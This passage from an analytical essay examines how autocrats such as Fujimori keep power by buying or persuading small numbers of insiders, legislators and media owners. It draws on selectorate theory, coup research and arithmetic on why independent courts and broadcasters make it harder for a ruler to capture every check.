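An argument for leaving a ruler has to outweigh all of these incentives. A Peruvian legislator paid $20,000 a month to back Fujimori was receiving more than twice his official pay and expenses, and an argument for leaving would have had to matter more to him than that money.

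A ruler's promises are also less convincing than most people's. Kim and Sudduth (2021), in *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships*, explain that no independent authority can make a dictator keep a deal to share power, so insiders rely on being able to remove him. Generous pay may even alarm them. In *Three Roads to a Coup*, Smith, one of the creators of selectorate theory, finds that coups are more likely both when leaders underpay their supporters and when they pay more than conditions seem to require. Overpaid supporters have reason to fear a purge. If an autocrat pays 100 people $1 million each a year and finds that she needs only 60, she can save $40 million by dropping the other 40, and promising them that their jobs are safe is unlikely to reassure them.

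Argument is more likely to persuade people who already half agree and whom nobody is paying or threatening. These might include a judge with a difficult case, or a legislator from a party close to the government's. Argument may also change what supporters expect each other to do. If every member of a coalition thinks the others are about to desert, each has reason to desert first, so convincing a few dozen people that the rest will stay could keep a ruler in office without changing what any of them thinks of her. But these people usually know each other and can ask whether the others plan to stay.

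No method works on some people. McMillan and Zoido suspect that the family that owned *El Comercio* valued its reputation too highly to sell. The newspaper was also financially healthy.

### Ten legislators instead of several hundred thousand voters

If seats follow votes, Fujimori's party would have needed about 8 percent more of the national vote, or several hundred thousand more people, to win its ten missing seats at the election. Ten legislators gave it the same majority, so winning them over by argument would have achieved as much as a very successful national campaign.

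The substitution was possible because any ten legislators would do and because a vote in Congress counts no matter why it was cast. It also depended on the public not finding out. In Hungary in 2016, the government was two votes short of the supermajority it needed to amend the constitution, and in South Korea in 2024, the opposition needed eight votes from the president's party to impeach him. Persuading so few people could have been enough in either case. But the rest of the country can object afterwards, and in Peru the majority Montesinos had bought in the spring could not save the government in September.

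A few dozen people are a much worse substitute for mass support when millions must act themselves, such as by voting in a referendum. The few dozen can still influence the result through the media they own or by counting the votes dishonestly.

### How institutions raise the number

A ruler who controls one institution can use it to capture the others. McMillan and Zoido give several examples from Peru, where closing Congress in 1992 helped Fujimori take control of the judges, and a compliant judge then helped him take a television channel. Once he controlled the channels, opposition politicians could still hold press conferences, but almost nobody saw them.

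When institutions are independent, capturing one does not give the ruler the others, so she has to win over each separately. Suppose she has an even chance of capturing each of the legislature, the courts and the main broadcasters. Her chance of getting all three is one in two if capturing the legislature also gives her the other two, but one in eight if she has to win over each separately.

Each independent broadcaster raises the number further. If each news outlet's owner has a 95 percent chance of agreeing to keep quiet, a ruler has about a 77 percent chance of silencing every outlet when there are five, and about an 8 percent chance when there are 50. McMillan and Zoido consider the media the most important check because legislators and judges restrain a government mainly by threatening to expose it to the public. A ruler who controls them but not television has therefore gained very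 little.

An institution limits a ruler only if its members can safely refuse the ruler's demands. Peru had courts, but the government could dismiss nearly three quarters of the judges. In dictatorships, parties and legislatures can help the ruler. Kim and Sudduth studied 118 authoritarian countries between 1946 and 2010 and found that these institutions reduced the number of coups in which insiders replace the leader but keep the regime. This is probably because the institutions let insiders watch the ruler and settle disputes without violence. They had no significant effect on coups that aim to replace the whole ruling group, which made up 193 of the 310 attempts.

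Selectorate theory also implies that courts and a free press may be fragile. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, leaders provide both because their power depends on a large coalition. If that is right, a leader who finds a way to govern with fewer supporters loses her reason to leave judges and journalists alone.
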